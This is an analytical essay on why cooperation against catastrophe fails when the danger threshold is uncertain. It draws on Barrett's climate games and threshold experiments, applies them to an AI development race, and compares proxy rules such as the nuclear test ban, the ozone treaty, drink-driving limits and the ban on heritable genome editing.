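A government may hesitate to punish a massacre because it doesn't know what other governments have seen. Cooperation can also fail when all governments have the same evidence but it doesn't show where a danger begins. Climate negotiators agree that warming could become catastrophic, but they don't know at what temperature. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett analyzed how this uncertainty affects their willingness to cut emissions.

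### Free riding and coordination

In a free-rider problem, which game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma, each party does best by not contributing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everyone contributed. In a coordination problem, each party is willing to contribute as long as the others do.

Suppose that two countries can each make one deep cut in emissions, at a cost of 6, and that a catastrophe would cost each of them 10. In one version, scientists know that preventing the catastrophe takes both cuts. In the other, they know only that it takes either one cut or two, with equal odds. These are one country's average payoffs:

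| | The other cuts | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Known threshold: this country cuts** | −6 | −16 |
| **Known threshold: it doesn't** | −10 | −10 |
| **Unknown threshold: this country cuts** | −6 | −11 |
| **Unknown threshold: it doesn't** | −5 | −10 |

When the threshold is known, each country wants to match the other. If its neighbour cuts, a country loses 6 by cutting too and 10 by refusing, so two countries that trust each other will both cut.

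With an unknown threshold, each cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by 50 percentage points. This is worth 5 to the country making the cut, but the country gives up 6 to make it. So neither country cuts and both lose 10, though each would have lost only 6 if both had cut. This happens even though the second version is physically easier than the first, since a single cut might be enough.

If each country stood to lose more than 12 in a catastrophe, a cut would be worthwhile even with the threshold unknown. When the threshold is known, any loss above 6 is enough to make joint cuts stable.

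Barrett's model extends this reasoning to many countries. When they know the threshold, even a slight cut in one country's effort triggers the full loss, so "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". A treaty then only has to help countries settle on the better of two stable outcomes. When they don't know the threshold, a slight cut makes catastrophe only slightly more likely, which is a weak deterrent. Countries may then end up doing less than they would with a known threshold, even though collectively they want to do more.

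Uncertainty about the size of the damage has no such effect in the model, provided the expected loss is large enough. Barrett's example is the Y2K computer bug. People knew the date on which old software might fail but not how bad the failures would be.

Countries may fail to cooperate even when they know the threshold. In one of Barrett's examples, twenty countries would gain collectively from avoiding a catastrophe if each stood to lose at least 50, but each would do its share voluntarily only if the loss was at least 421. Barrett attributes the gap to emission cuts also slowing gradual warming, which reduces the loss for a country that drops out.

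### Poker chips and a spinning wheel

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments, and nobody told them the game was about climate change.

Each student began with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid 5 cents to every member of the group, but if the group bought too few chips, every member lost a further sum. In the treatment with full certainty, that sum was €15 and the group needed 150 chips. In the other treatments, after the students had bought their chips, a computerised wheel set the loss at between €10 and €20, the threshold at between 100 and 200 chips, or both.

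| What the group didn't know | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| The damage | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

In both groups that failed under full certainty, one member had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was unknown, only one group in ten bought enough to have any chance of success, and that chance was 7%.

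Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. With full certainty, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, groups proposed about 166 chips on average, pledged about 158 and bought 77. Many students said afterwards that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute. Still, the most common choice was to buy just the ten cheap chips, which was less selfish than the theory's prediction of buying none.

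The result on damage was tested only with losses large enough to be worth preventing. A student who bought no chips instead of 15 would save €6 and forgo 75 cents of the shared return, so a known threshold could keep a group cooperating only if the loss exceeded €5.25. The students didn't know how large the loss would be, but they knew it would be at least €10.

The players also faced the same uncertainty, since all of them knew the range and the odds. That differs from a disagreement in which some people are sure the loss will be large and others are sure it will be trivial. A player who expected to lose only €3 would have had no selfish reason to buy 15 chips, even if the threshold had been known.

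### How precise the warning has to be

The theory also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Suppose everyone is buying enough chips to be completely safe, and one player considers buying one fewer. The player saves €1 and forgoes 5 cents, a gain of 95 cents. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, that missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*. Cooperation is stable only while the added risk costs at least as much as the player gains, which gives a maximum width of:

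**w = X / (c − b)**

Here *X* is the loss, *c* is the price of an expensive chip and *b* is its return to the buyer. With a €15 loss, *w* is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on either side of that line with 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups bought enough to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of it. When it lay between 140 and 160, all ten groups failed. The share of students who kept their pledges fell from 98% with a known threshold to 80% with the narrowest range and 18% with the widest.

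Under the formula, the range of possible thresholds that a group can tolerate grows only in proportion to the loss. For cooperation to be stable with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200, the loss would have to be €95 per player, more than six times the loss in the experiment.

### Warnings in the middle of the game

Real negotiators meet repeatedly, and they may learn more about a danger as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, built both features into a game for 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could put up to $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

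Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between zero and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning. One version narrowed the range by 70%, to between $84 and $156, and the other by 90%, to between $108 and $132.

The vaguer warning had no reliable effect. After the more precise one, groups paid in an average of $124, significantly more than the $101 paid in by groups that received no warning. The share of groups reaching $120 was 90% with a known threshold, 30% with no warning, 40% with the vague warning and 70% with the precise one. With only ten groups per treatment, the rise from 30% to 70% wasn't statistically significant.

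Most groups that received the precise warning also contributed too little to be fully safe. Reaching $132 would have cost each player about $2 more than a fair share of $120, but only 20% of the groups reached it.

Wide uncertainty was less harmful here than in the one-round games. Groups that never received a warning still had an average 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with almost no chance in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. Seeing what others actually pay may help people keep cooperating, though the games also differ in other ways.

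In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), the same researchers then tested a warning that brought bad news. They recruited 750 people online to play a similar game in groups of five, with 25 groups per treatment. Groups in the two warning treatments first heard that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that it was between 135 and 165 in one treatment and between 145 and 155 in the other. In both, the average threshold rose from half of the group's money to three quarters.

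Both warnings raised contributions. All the groups that received the more precise warning reached 100 tokens, the original average, compared with 80% of the groups that received no warning. But only 36% of the groups with the more precise warning reached 150 tokens, and 28% of those with the vaguer one. Groups that had known from the start that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 also reached 150 tokens 28% of the time, so neither warning significantly improved on that rate.

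Two other results complicate Barrett's theory. In the easier baseline, with an average threshold of 100 tokens, uncertainty didn't significantly lower contributions, perhaps because the range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier repeated games. And only 64% of groups that knew they needed exactly 150 tokens reached that total. Certainty therefore helps less when avoiding the danger requires large contributions.

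### Whether the result carries over to AI

If frontier AI resembles these games, advocates of restraint have more to gain from establishing which step would cause a catastrophe than from establishing whether it would kill millions or billions. Such a step might be letting models design their successors without human supervision. Governments that agreed on the step could each refrain from taking it on the condition that the others did too.

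This lesson applies only to people who already think the expected loss is large. Many of those who resist limits on AI think a catastrophe is very unlikely, so their estimate of the expected loss is lower. Persuading them that the danger is real would still matter, because a few companies or governments that dismissed it could cause an agreement among the rest to collapse.

Doubt about whether a threshold exists can have the same effect. Suppose the students in Magdeburg had known that the threshold, if there was one, was 150 chips. If they thought it 50% likely to exist, their expected loss would have been €7.50, still above the €5.25 needed for cooperation. If they thought it one-third likely, their expected loss would have been €5, and self-interest would no longer have been enough to sustain cooperation. An AI catastrophe could be so severe that even a small probability justifies restraint,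 provided everyone agrees where the threshold would be.

However, the danger from AI may rise with each improvement, without a sharp threshold. In that case, better science would never find the known threshold that Barrett's solution depends on. If there is a threshold, developers may find it too late. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares coordination failures in labour markets and AI, points out that what counts as a dangerous capability may stay unclear until after someone has built it.

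Unlike the students, AI developers don't know the range or the odds. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, review earlier work suggesting that cooperation suffers especially badly when people don't know how likely each possible threshold is. They name AI as an example of the wider problem. In their own model, people can pay to learn the threshold, but this is worthwhile only if the information costs much less than contributing. Cheap information makes groups more successful, and sharing it allows cooperation to start at lower levels of risk. False information, especially from well-connected sources, has the opposite effect. The model's players are very simple, but its results give governments a reason to fund tests of dangerous capabilities and share the findings.

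### A few competitors with much to gain

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Barrett found that a treaty among three or fewer countries could prevent a catastrophe with a known threshold even where self-interest alone would not. Each country would stay in because the others would credibly cut back their own efforts if it left, leading to catastrophe. He also found that countries can sometimes coordinate around an uncertain threshold if there are few of them, the uncertainty is narrow and the loss is enormous. AI plausibly meets the first and third conditions.

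In the chip game, generous players could make up for a selfish one, but if one AI company builds a dangerous model, its rivals can't undo that by holding back. Restraint also means giving up profit or military advantage, and a company that slows down alone may hand both to a competitor.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rivals expressed support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies would slow down out of self-interest. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the leading company's technology is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's progress raises its profits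 at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*.

In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate *λ* while the leader is ahead of safety. Two companies that start level with safety then face three possibilities:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they can't sustain a lasting slowdown.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and slowing down are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.
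- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, slowing down is stable and an all-out race isn't.

When *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The second is higher because a company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because a company then gains less by racing instead of keeping pace with safety.

Secrecy makes the middle case worse. If each company can see only the AI models its rival has released, a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, so the slowdown lasts only if that response comes soon enough. Unlike real companies, those in the theoretical model always know the exact level of safety. The theoretical model therefore shows that private gains can defeat cooperation even when the threshold is known.

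*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives severity a much larger role. It models two states that either pause or race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically important field. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider loss of control only moderately bad compared with the value of winning, both race, especially when they are almost level. If they consider it worse, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. If they consider it worse still, each pauses whatever the other does.

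This is compatible with Barrett's theory, in which countries coordinate only if the loss is also large enough. Roussel and colleagues fix the risk of racing at 15% and give each state a simple choice, so they leave out disputes over which step is dangerous. They conclude that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control. But public fear is weak evidence of how governments weigh the risk. Two of the researchers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

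It is also disputed how much the winner of an AI race would gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If governments shared that doubt, they would have less reason to race, even if they were just as uncertain about where the danger point is.

Barrett joked that countries could solve the climate problem by building a Doomsday Machine, programmed to cause a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a set level. For AI, governments could choose a visible line, such as a limit on computing power, without knowing whether it marked the real danger. A company that crossed it might suffer no harm, so the deterrent would have to come from other governments, much as trade restrictions helped enforce the treaty protecting the ozone layer.

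## How some diffuse or future harms gained enforceable rules

Governments have sometimes controlled dangers that were statistical, invisible or still to come by adopting a proxy rule, which applies to something officials can check. They did this for fallout from nuclear tests, the thinning of the ozone layer, drink-driving, and edits to human genes that children would inherit. For drink-driving, the rule limits the alcohol in a driver's blood.

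These four cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they can show how such rules come about, but not how often people who seek them succeed.

### Fallout from nuclear tests

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the announced danger zone, and its 23 crew members developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American officials blamed hepatitis, but many Japanese saw him as the hydrogen bomb's first victim, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against such weapons. The ash also fell on people in the Marshall Islands, who received far less attention.

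The crew were unusually legible victims. Most fallout drifted around the world and gave everyone a small extra dose of radiation. If it caused additional cancers, nobody could tell those patients from other cancer patients, and scientists argued bitterly about how many there would be. The chemist Linus Pauling thought the toll would be large, and in 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The physicist Edward Teller compared the risk from worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight.

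Campaigners could measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body treats much like calcium. It fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk stored some of it in their bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents to send in milk teeth, and over the next dozen years they collected roughly 300,000. The first results, in 1961, showed more strontium-90 in children born in the mid-1950s than in those born at the start of the decade. The teeth showed that fallout had entered the bodies of local children, though not that any child was ill. Parents could understand that finding even while Pauling and Teller disagreed about cancer.

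Talks on banning all nuclear tests began in 1958 but stalled over underground tests, because distant instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the two countries and Britain agreed to leave underground tests out of the ban. Their negotiators then finished the text in less than two weeks.

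The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), usually called the Partial Test Ban, took effect that October. Its first article, reproduced in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, forbids any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It forbids an explosion anywhere else only if it "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. Members also may not take part in another country's forbidden tests. Any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is a breach, whatever its size, so applying the main rule does not require estimating radiation doses or counting cancers.

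The treaty set up no inspectorate and had little need for one, because each side could already detect the other's atmospheric tests by sampling the air for debris. The nuclear powers also gave up little, because they could move their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Countries still developing their first weapons had more to lose. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, but before the court ruled on whether the tests were legal, France announced that it would stop.

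The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept the main rule and never tested a weapon in the atmosphere again. They were less careful about the clause on debris, and some underground tests leaked radioactivity across a border. Governments complained, but nobody imposed a serious penalty. A small accidental leak is easier to excuse than an atmospheric test, even if the treaty forbids both.

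The treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to limit nuclear weapons. Once the fallout stopped, the public lost its most personal reason to object to testing. The treaty let one third of its members call a conference to amend it, and in 1991 members used this power to propose also banning underground tests. The proposal failed because any amendment needed the consent of all three original powers. Governments adopted a separate treaty against all nuclear tests in 1996, but it has still not come into force.

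### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. CFCs are stable enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone.

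Other governments were slower to act. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement on research and cooperation that limited no chemicals. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40%. NASA's satellite images soon showed the loss as a dark patch over Antarctica, which people began calling a hole, though some ozone remained. The images let people see the loss, and they already knew from sunburn that ultraviolet light damages skin. Still, no doctor could attribute a particular patient's cancer to CFCs.

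The cause of the ozone hole was also uncertain when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Research flights over Antarctica that would link the ozone loss to chlorine were still under way. The preamble to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* describes earlier national and regional controls on CFCs as precautionary, and the protocol itself was largely a precaution too.

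Negotiators did not set a limit on ozone loss, which no country could control alone, or on skin cancers, which nobody could trace to a source. They limited the chemicals. Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, reproduces the formula:

**Consumption = production + imports − exports**

A government multiplies the amount of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which measures the damage it does per tonne, and then adds up the results. CFC-11 has a potential of 1 and CFC-113 a potential of 0.8. Suppose that in 1986 a country made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, imported 10 tonnes of CFC-11 and exported 30. Its production counts as 140 weighted tonnes and its consumption, after adding imports and subtracting exports, as 120. The original Montreal Protocol first froze consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it by a fifth and finally by half, so this country's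 limit would fall from 120 to 96 and then to 60. It could choose which chemicals in the group to cut.

This was a threshold rule, but governments could apply it together because they all used the same formula and sent their figures to the same secretariat. As substitutes improved, governments moved towards a ban. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs for nearly all purposes by 1996.

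### How trade restrictions made joining pay

A country that stayed out of the protocol could have kept using cheap CFCs and attracted factories from countries that joined. To counter this, the protocol's original text on trade, UNEP's *Article 4*, required each member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. From 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members either. Other members could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. If the 30 tonnes in the example went to a non-member, the country's consumption would be 150 tonnes instead of 120, and it would have to make deeper cuts elsewhere. Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and to stop importing those products from non-members.

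The cost of staying out therefore rose with the number of countries inside. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 10, and staying out costs it 1 in lost trade for every member. The country does better outside if there are five members, but if there are fifteen it does better to join, which raises the cost for whoever is left. The trade rules could turn a free-rider problem into the kind of coordination problem that Barrett thinks treaties can solve. The protocol also couldn't take effect until countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so members controlled most of the market from the start.

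Brack, who studied the trade measures, reports that non-members were exempt if they could show they were meeting the limits. He also reports that negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the measures, with some stressing wider membership and others stressing that production had to be kept from moving abroad. Later additions extended the import bans to other groups of chemicals, according to UNEP.

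Nearly every country joined, so governments rarely had to carry out the threat, and the effect of the trade measures is hard to separate from the effect of the money offered to developing countries. Those countries got an extra ten years to meet the limits, and since 1991 rich countries have paid billions of dollars into a fund that covers the cost of switching. Industry's position also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed regulation for years but supported international limits from 1986, and expected to sell the substitutes.

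Some substitutes caused a different harm. Hydrofluorocarbons don't deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce them too.

The rule on CFCs has held well. Every United Nations member has joined the treaty, and scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by the 2060s over Antarctica. The worst known breach was discovered because scientists can check what governments report against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018, American government scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and emissions soon fell.

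### Drink-driving

Drunk drivers had been killing people since the early days of the car. But most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, so the danger in any one journey is a matter of probability. For a long time British police had to show that a particular driver was unfit to drive, often relying on a doctor's opinion of how he walked and talked.

Norway adopted a simpler rule in 1936, making it an offence to drive with more than a fixed level of alcohol in the blood. The best early evidence for such a limit came from Grand Rapids, Michigan, where researchers compared nearly 6,000 drivers who had crashed with more than 7,500 who had passed the same places without crashing. In their 1964 report, they estimated that drivers with 60 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood were about twice as likely to cause a crash as sober drivers, and that drivers with 100 milligrams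 were six or seven times as likely.

Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 set the limit for drivers at 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. A driver above the limit commits an offence even if he is driving well and the road is empty. Police could stop a driver they suspected of drinking and have him blow into a tube of crystals that changed colour, and a later blood or urine test measured the exact level. The limit is workable because the court relies on one test and the state can punish the driver without anyone else's cooperation.

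The Act also required much less than the temperance movement had demanded. People could still drink, and they could still drive, as long as they didn't drive soon after drinking. It inconvenienced drinkers who had to walk, take a taxi or stay sober, and it hurt pubs that customers could reach only by car. The transport minister, Barbara Castle, was widely unpopular for it at the time.

### How many deaths the limit prevented

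Britain's Department for Transport (2017) credits the limit with saving thousands of lives and notes that yearly drink-driving deaths fell 88%, from 1,640 in 1979 to 200 in 2015. But those figures begin twelve years after the Act, so they can't show its immediate effect. Cars, roads and hospitals also improved a great deal over those decades.

The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Forty years of the breathalyser* (2007) gives figures that start earlier. Before the Act, crashes in which the driver had been drinking killed or seriously injured about 13,000 people a year. Ten years later the number had fallen by roughly a quarter, to about 10,000, although traffic had grown. In 1997 the institute's chairman suggested that the Act might have prevented more than 62,000 deaths in thirty years. The institute conceded that nobody could accurately estimate the Act's share of the improvement, and the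 same law had also made the 70-mile-an-hour speed limit permanent.

The timing of the early fall is more convincing. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries at first dropped by about two thirds on weekend nights, when drunk driving is most common, but barely changed during commuting hours. The effect faded over the next few years, probably because drivers learned how unlikely the police were to test them. Bennett and Westwick's *Report on a study of Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967* had found that many British traffic officials expected the improvement not to last. Some people Bennett and Westwick heard from also thought the improvement was partly due to a government advertising campaign just before the Act.

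Scotland lowered its drink-drive limit from 80 milligrams to 50 in December 2014, while the rest of Great Britain stayed at 80. James and Francesconi report in *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders* that accidents in Scotland did not fall as a result, and they recommend better enforcement and measures aimed at the riskiest offenders. The British government nevertheless plans to lower the limit in England and Wales. A limit seems to save lives when drivers expect the police to catch them, and lowering it does little by itself.

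Most American states already had alcohol limits for drivers when victims' groups formed, but penalties were often light. In 1980 a driver with previous drink-driving convictions killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner in California, and her mother founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Its members told lawmakers and reporters about the children they had lost and insisted that people stop calling such deaths accidents. With the group's support, Congress used highway money to push states into raising the drinking age to 21 and, from 2000, into adopting a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Deaths in American crashes involving a drunk driver fell from about 21,000 in 1982 to under 10,000 in 2011, though safer cars and other laws contributed.

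Victims' groups persuaded legislators to tighten an existing, measurable offence and helped change what the public thought of people who committed it. *Saving lives by lowering legal drink drive limit* (Allsop, 2015) begins its case for a lower British limit with the observation that most people now think anyone who drinks should know that driving puts lives at risk. On that view, a crash after drinking looks reckless rather than unlucky.

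### Heritable genome editing

The norm against making gene-edited babies existed before any were born. Heritable editing means changing an embryo's genes and then using the embryo to start a pregnancy, so that the child carries the change and can pass it on. Researchers can also edit embryos that they never place in a womb, or edit a living patient's cells in a way that the patient's children don't inherit. Only heritable editing is almost universally prohibited.

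By 2015, scientists knew that CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise editing tool, could alter human embryos. That year Huang Junjiu's team in Guangzhou edited embryos that could never have developed into babies. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, report that opinion was split on whether even this research was acceptable, but that people generally condemned using edited embryos for reproduction. Later in 2015, the organisers of an international summit opposed any such use until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. An edit might miss its target or affect only some of the embryo's cells, and a child born from that embryo would live with the effects.

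Older rules already restricted heritable genome editing in some countries. The Oviedo Convention of 1997 prohibits it and binds 29 European countries, according to Biopolitical Times' *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. China's 2003 ethical guidelines also prohibited it but set no penalties. A Library of Congress review (2018) found that a medical institution that broke China's assisted reproduction rules faced a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, about $4,300, and that no law specifically made it a crime to create gene-edited babies.

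In November 2018, the world learned that He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to protect the twins from HIV, which their father carried. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to an unknown risk for very little benefit. A third child from the experiment was born later.

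South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case* reported that a Shenzhen court found He Jiankui had forged documents to get past an ethics review and had deceived the doctors who implanted the embryos. No law had been written for such a case, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The fine was a hundred times the maximum under the assisted reproduction rules. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. Chemistry World reports that all three received lifetime bans from reproductive medicine.

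China then added the missing offense to its criminal law. Since March 2021, anyone who illegally implants a gene-edited human embryo has faced up to seven years in prison, China Daily reported. The norm had existed for years, but China gave it a specific penalty only after three births and a scandal.

The case also showed how hard such a breach is to detect. The ethics review and the hospital's checks both failed. A journalist found the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials, and He, who wanted the credit, had already prepared videos announcing the twins' birth. Because an edited baby looks like any other, a clinic that kept quiet might have escaped notice for years.

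### The genome-editing rules in 2026

In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) examined the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited heritable genome editing, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. In 2024 a Chinese government ethics committee issued a guideline that called any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible, but left open the possibility of trials once scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Zou and colleagues read the guideline's tone as friendlier to innovation than earlier policy.

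The American rule could lapse because it is a clause in the yearly spending law, which Congress has to keep renewing. The clause forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials that would create or modify embryos with heritable changes. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy predicted in *The likely future of heritable human genome editing* (2025) that the technique would not reach clinics soon because it had no good use, faced political resistance and offered little money.

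Investors and founders have since become more interested in embryo editing. NPR (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Cathy Tie had announced the first company openly planning to make gene-edited babies, and that some observers thought the Trump administration might relax the rules. By March 2026 she had closed it and started another (Cross, 2026, *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another*). USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that another start-up, Preventive, has looked for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, although its founder says the research is still preclinical. In June 2026 a new experiment on single-cell human embryos made some scientists worry that others would go further (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*).

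Tie's new company, Origin Genomics, wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. When *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) described the company's work that September, the prohibition on gene-edited babies was still in place. He Jiankui's experiment remains the only publicly known case of births from edited embryos. So the rule has held for years, but few people had a strong reason to break it during that time. That is changing, and a single country with looser rules could serve patients from everywhere else.

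### What the four rules have in common

| Danger | What the rule forbids | What remains possible | Identified victims before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer from fallout | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space or under water | Underground tests | Yes |
| Loss of ozone | Making and using listed chemicals above a limit, later almost entirely | Substitutes | No |
| Drunk driving | Driving with too much alcohol in the blood | Drinking or driving separately | Yes |
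| Harm from heritable edits | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Embryo screening, laboratory research, treating patients | No |

Each rule applies to a step before the injury that outsiders can observe or measure. A limit on computing power would do the same for AI. The protection depends on how closely that step tracks the danger. Ozone-depleting potential tracks it well because chemists understood how each gas destroys ozone. Blood alcohol predicts crash risk well on average, but a limit on it misses exhausted drivers who have drunk nothing. The ban on atmospheric tests stopped most fallout but hardly affected the arms race.

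Each rule let people keep something else they valued, which made it easier to accept. Nuclear powers kept their weapons programmes, families kept their refrigerators, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening embryos instead of editing them. The alternative did not always have to be ready in advance. In 1987, industry had no good replacement for some uses of CFCs, but the prospect of a limit gave companies a reason to develop one.

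Victims played different roles in producing these rules. The fallout that hit the *Lucky Dragon* started a public campaign, which the evidence of fallout in baby teeth then helped to sustain. Drink-driving had victims for decades before Britain set an alcohol limit that police could enforce. Countries agreed rules on ozone loss and blinding lasers without an identified victim, but people knew what the injury would be. The norm against heritable genome editing also came before any victim, and the birth of three edited children helped make breaking it a crime in China. No one has publicly shown that the edits made the children ill, so the court punished He Jiankui for exposing them to a risk and for deceiving people.

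A harm needs more than a measurable stand-in to gain an enforceable rule. Governments can count tonnes of carbon dioxide about as well as they could count tonnes of CFCs, but climate change, which already provokes a weak moral response, has no equally strong rule. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could switch to other products, whereas fossil fuels ran most of the world economy and their producers had far more to lose.

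## How gatekeepers, costs and checking limit what legibility can do

Legibility may matter less than it seems if producers' losses explain why carbon dioxide is regulated less strictly than CFCs, or if a few influential organisations decide which harms get a campaign.

### Who picks the causes

In late 2009 the political scientist Charli Carpenter held six focus groups with 43 people from leading organisations in human security, a field that covers human rights, development, aid and arms control. She asked them which important problems the field was neglecting and published some of their answers in *The Top 12 Emerging Human Security Issues of the Next Decade* (2010), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva.

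Some of the neglected harms were hard to see. Poor eyesight in developing countries cost an estimated $269 billion a year in lost output, but it seemed minor next to malaria. Millions of young children died each year of preventable diseases while their governments spent money on palaces and armies, and no court could try anyone for it. But participants also named gangs as a neglected problem. A shopkeeper shot by a drug cartel is as legible a victim as one shot by a soldier, yet human security organisations mostly watched states, militias and terrorists.

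*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues, 2014) sorts the participants' accounts of how organisations choose issues into five sets of factors: who promotes the issue, which organisation might adopt it, the wider political context, the issue itself, and relations within the network. When participants judged particular issues, they brought up the last two much more consistently than the others. Carpenter and colleagues add that relations within the network help shape how people in it perceive an issue's merits. A harm may therefore look clear and serious to an organisation partly because its partners already treat it that way.

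Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) calls the most influential organisations gatekeepers. They include the United Nations, the World Health Organization (WHO), Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book lists what makes them more likely to adopt an issue: an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a clear problem with a credible solution, and emotional appeal. It also helps if the issue differs from their existing causes, but not too much. Much of this list describes legibility, so Carpenter's theory is only partly a rival to the legibility explanation.

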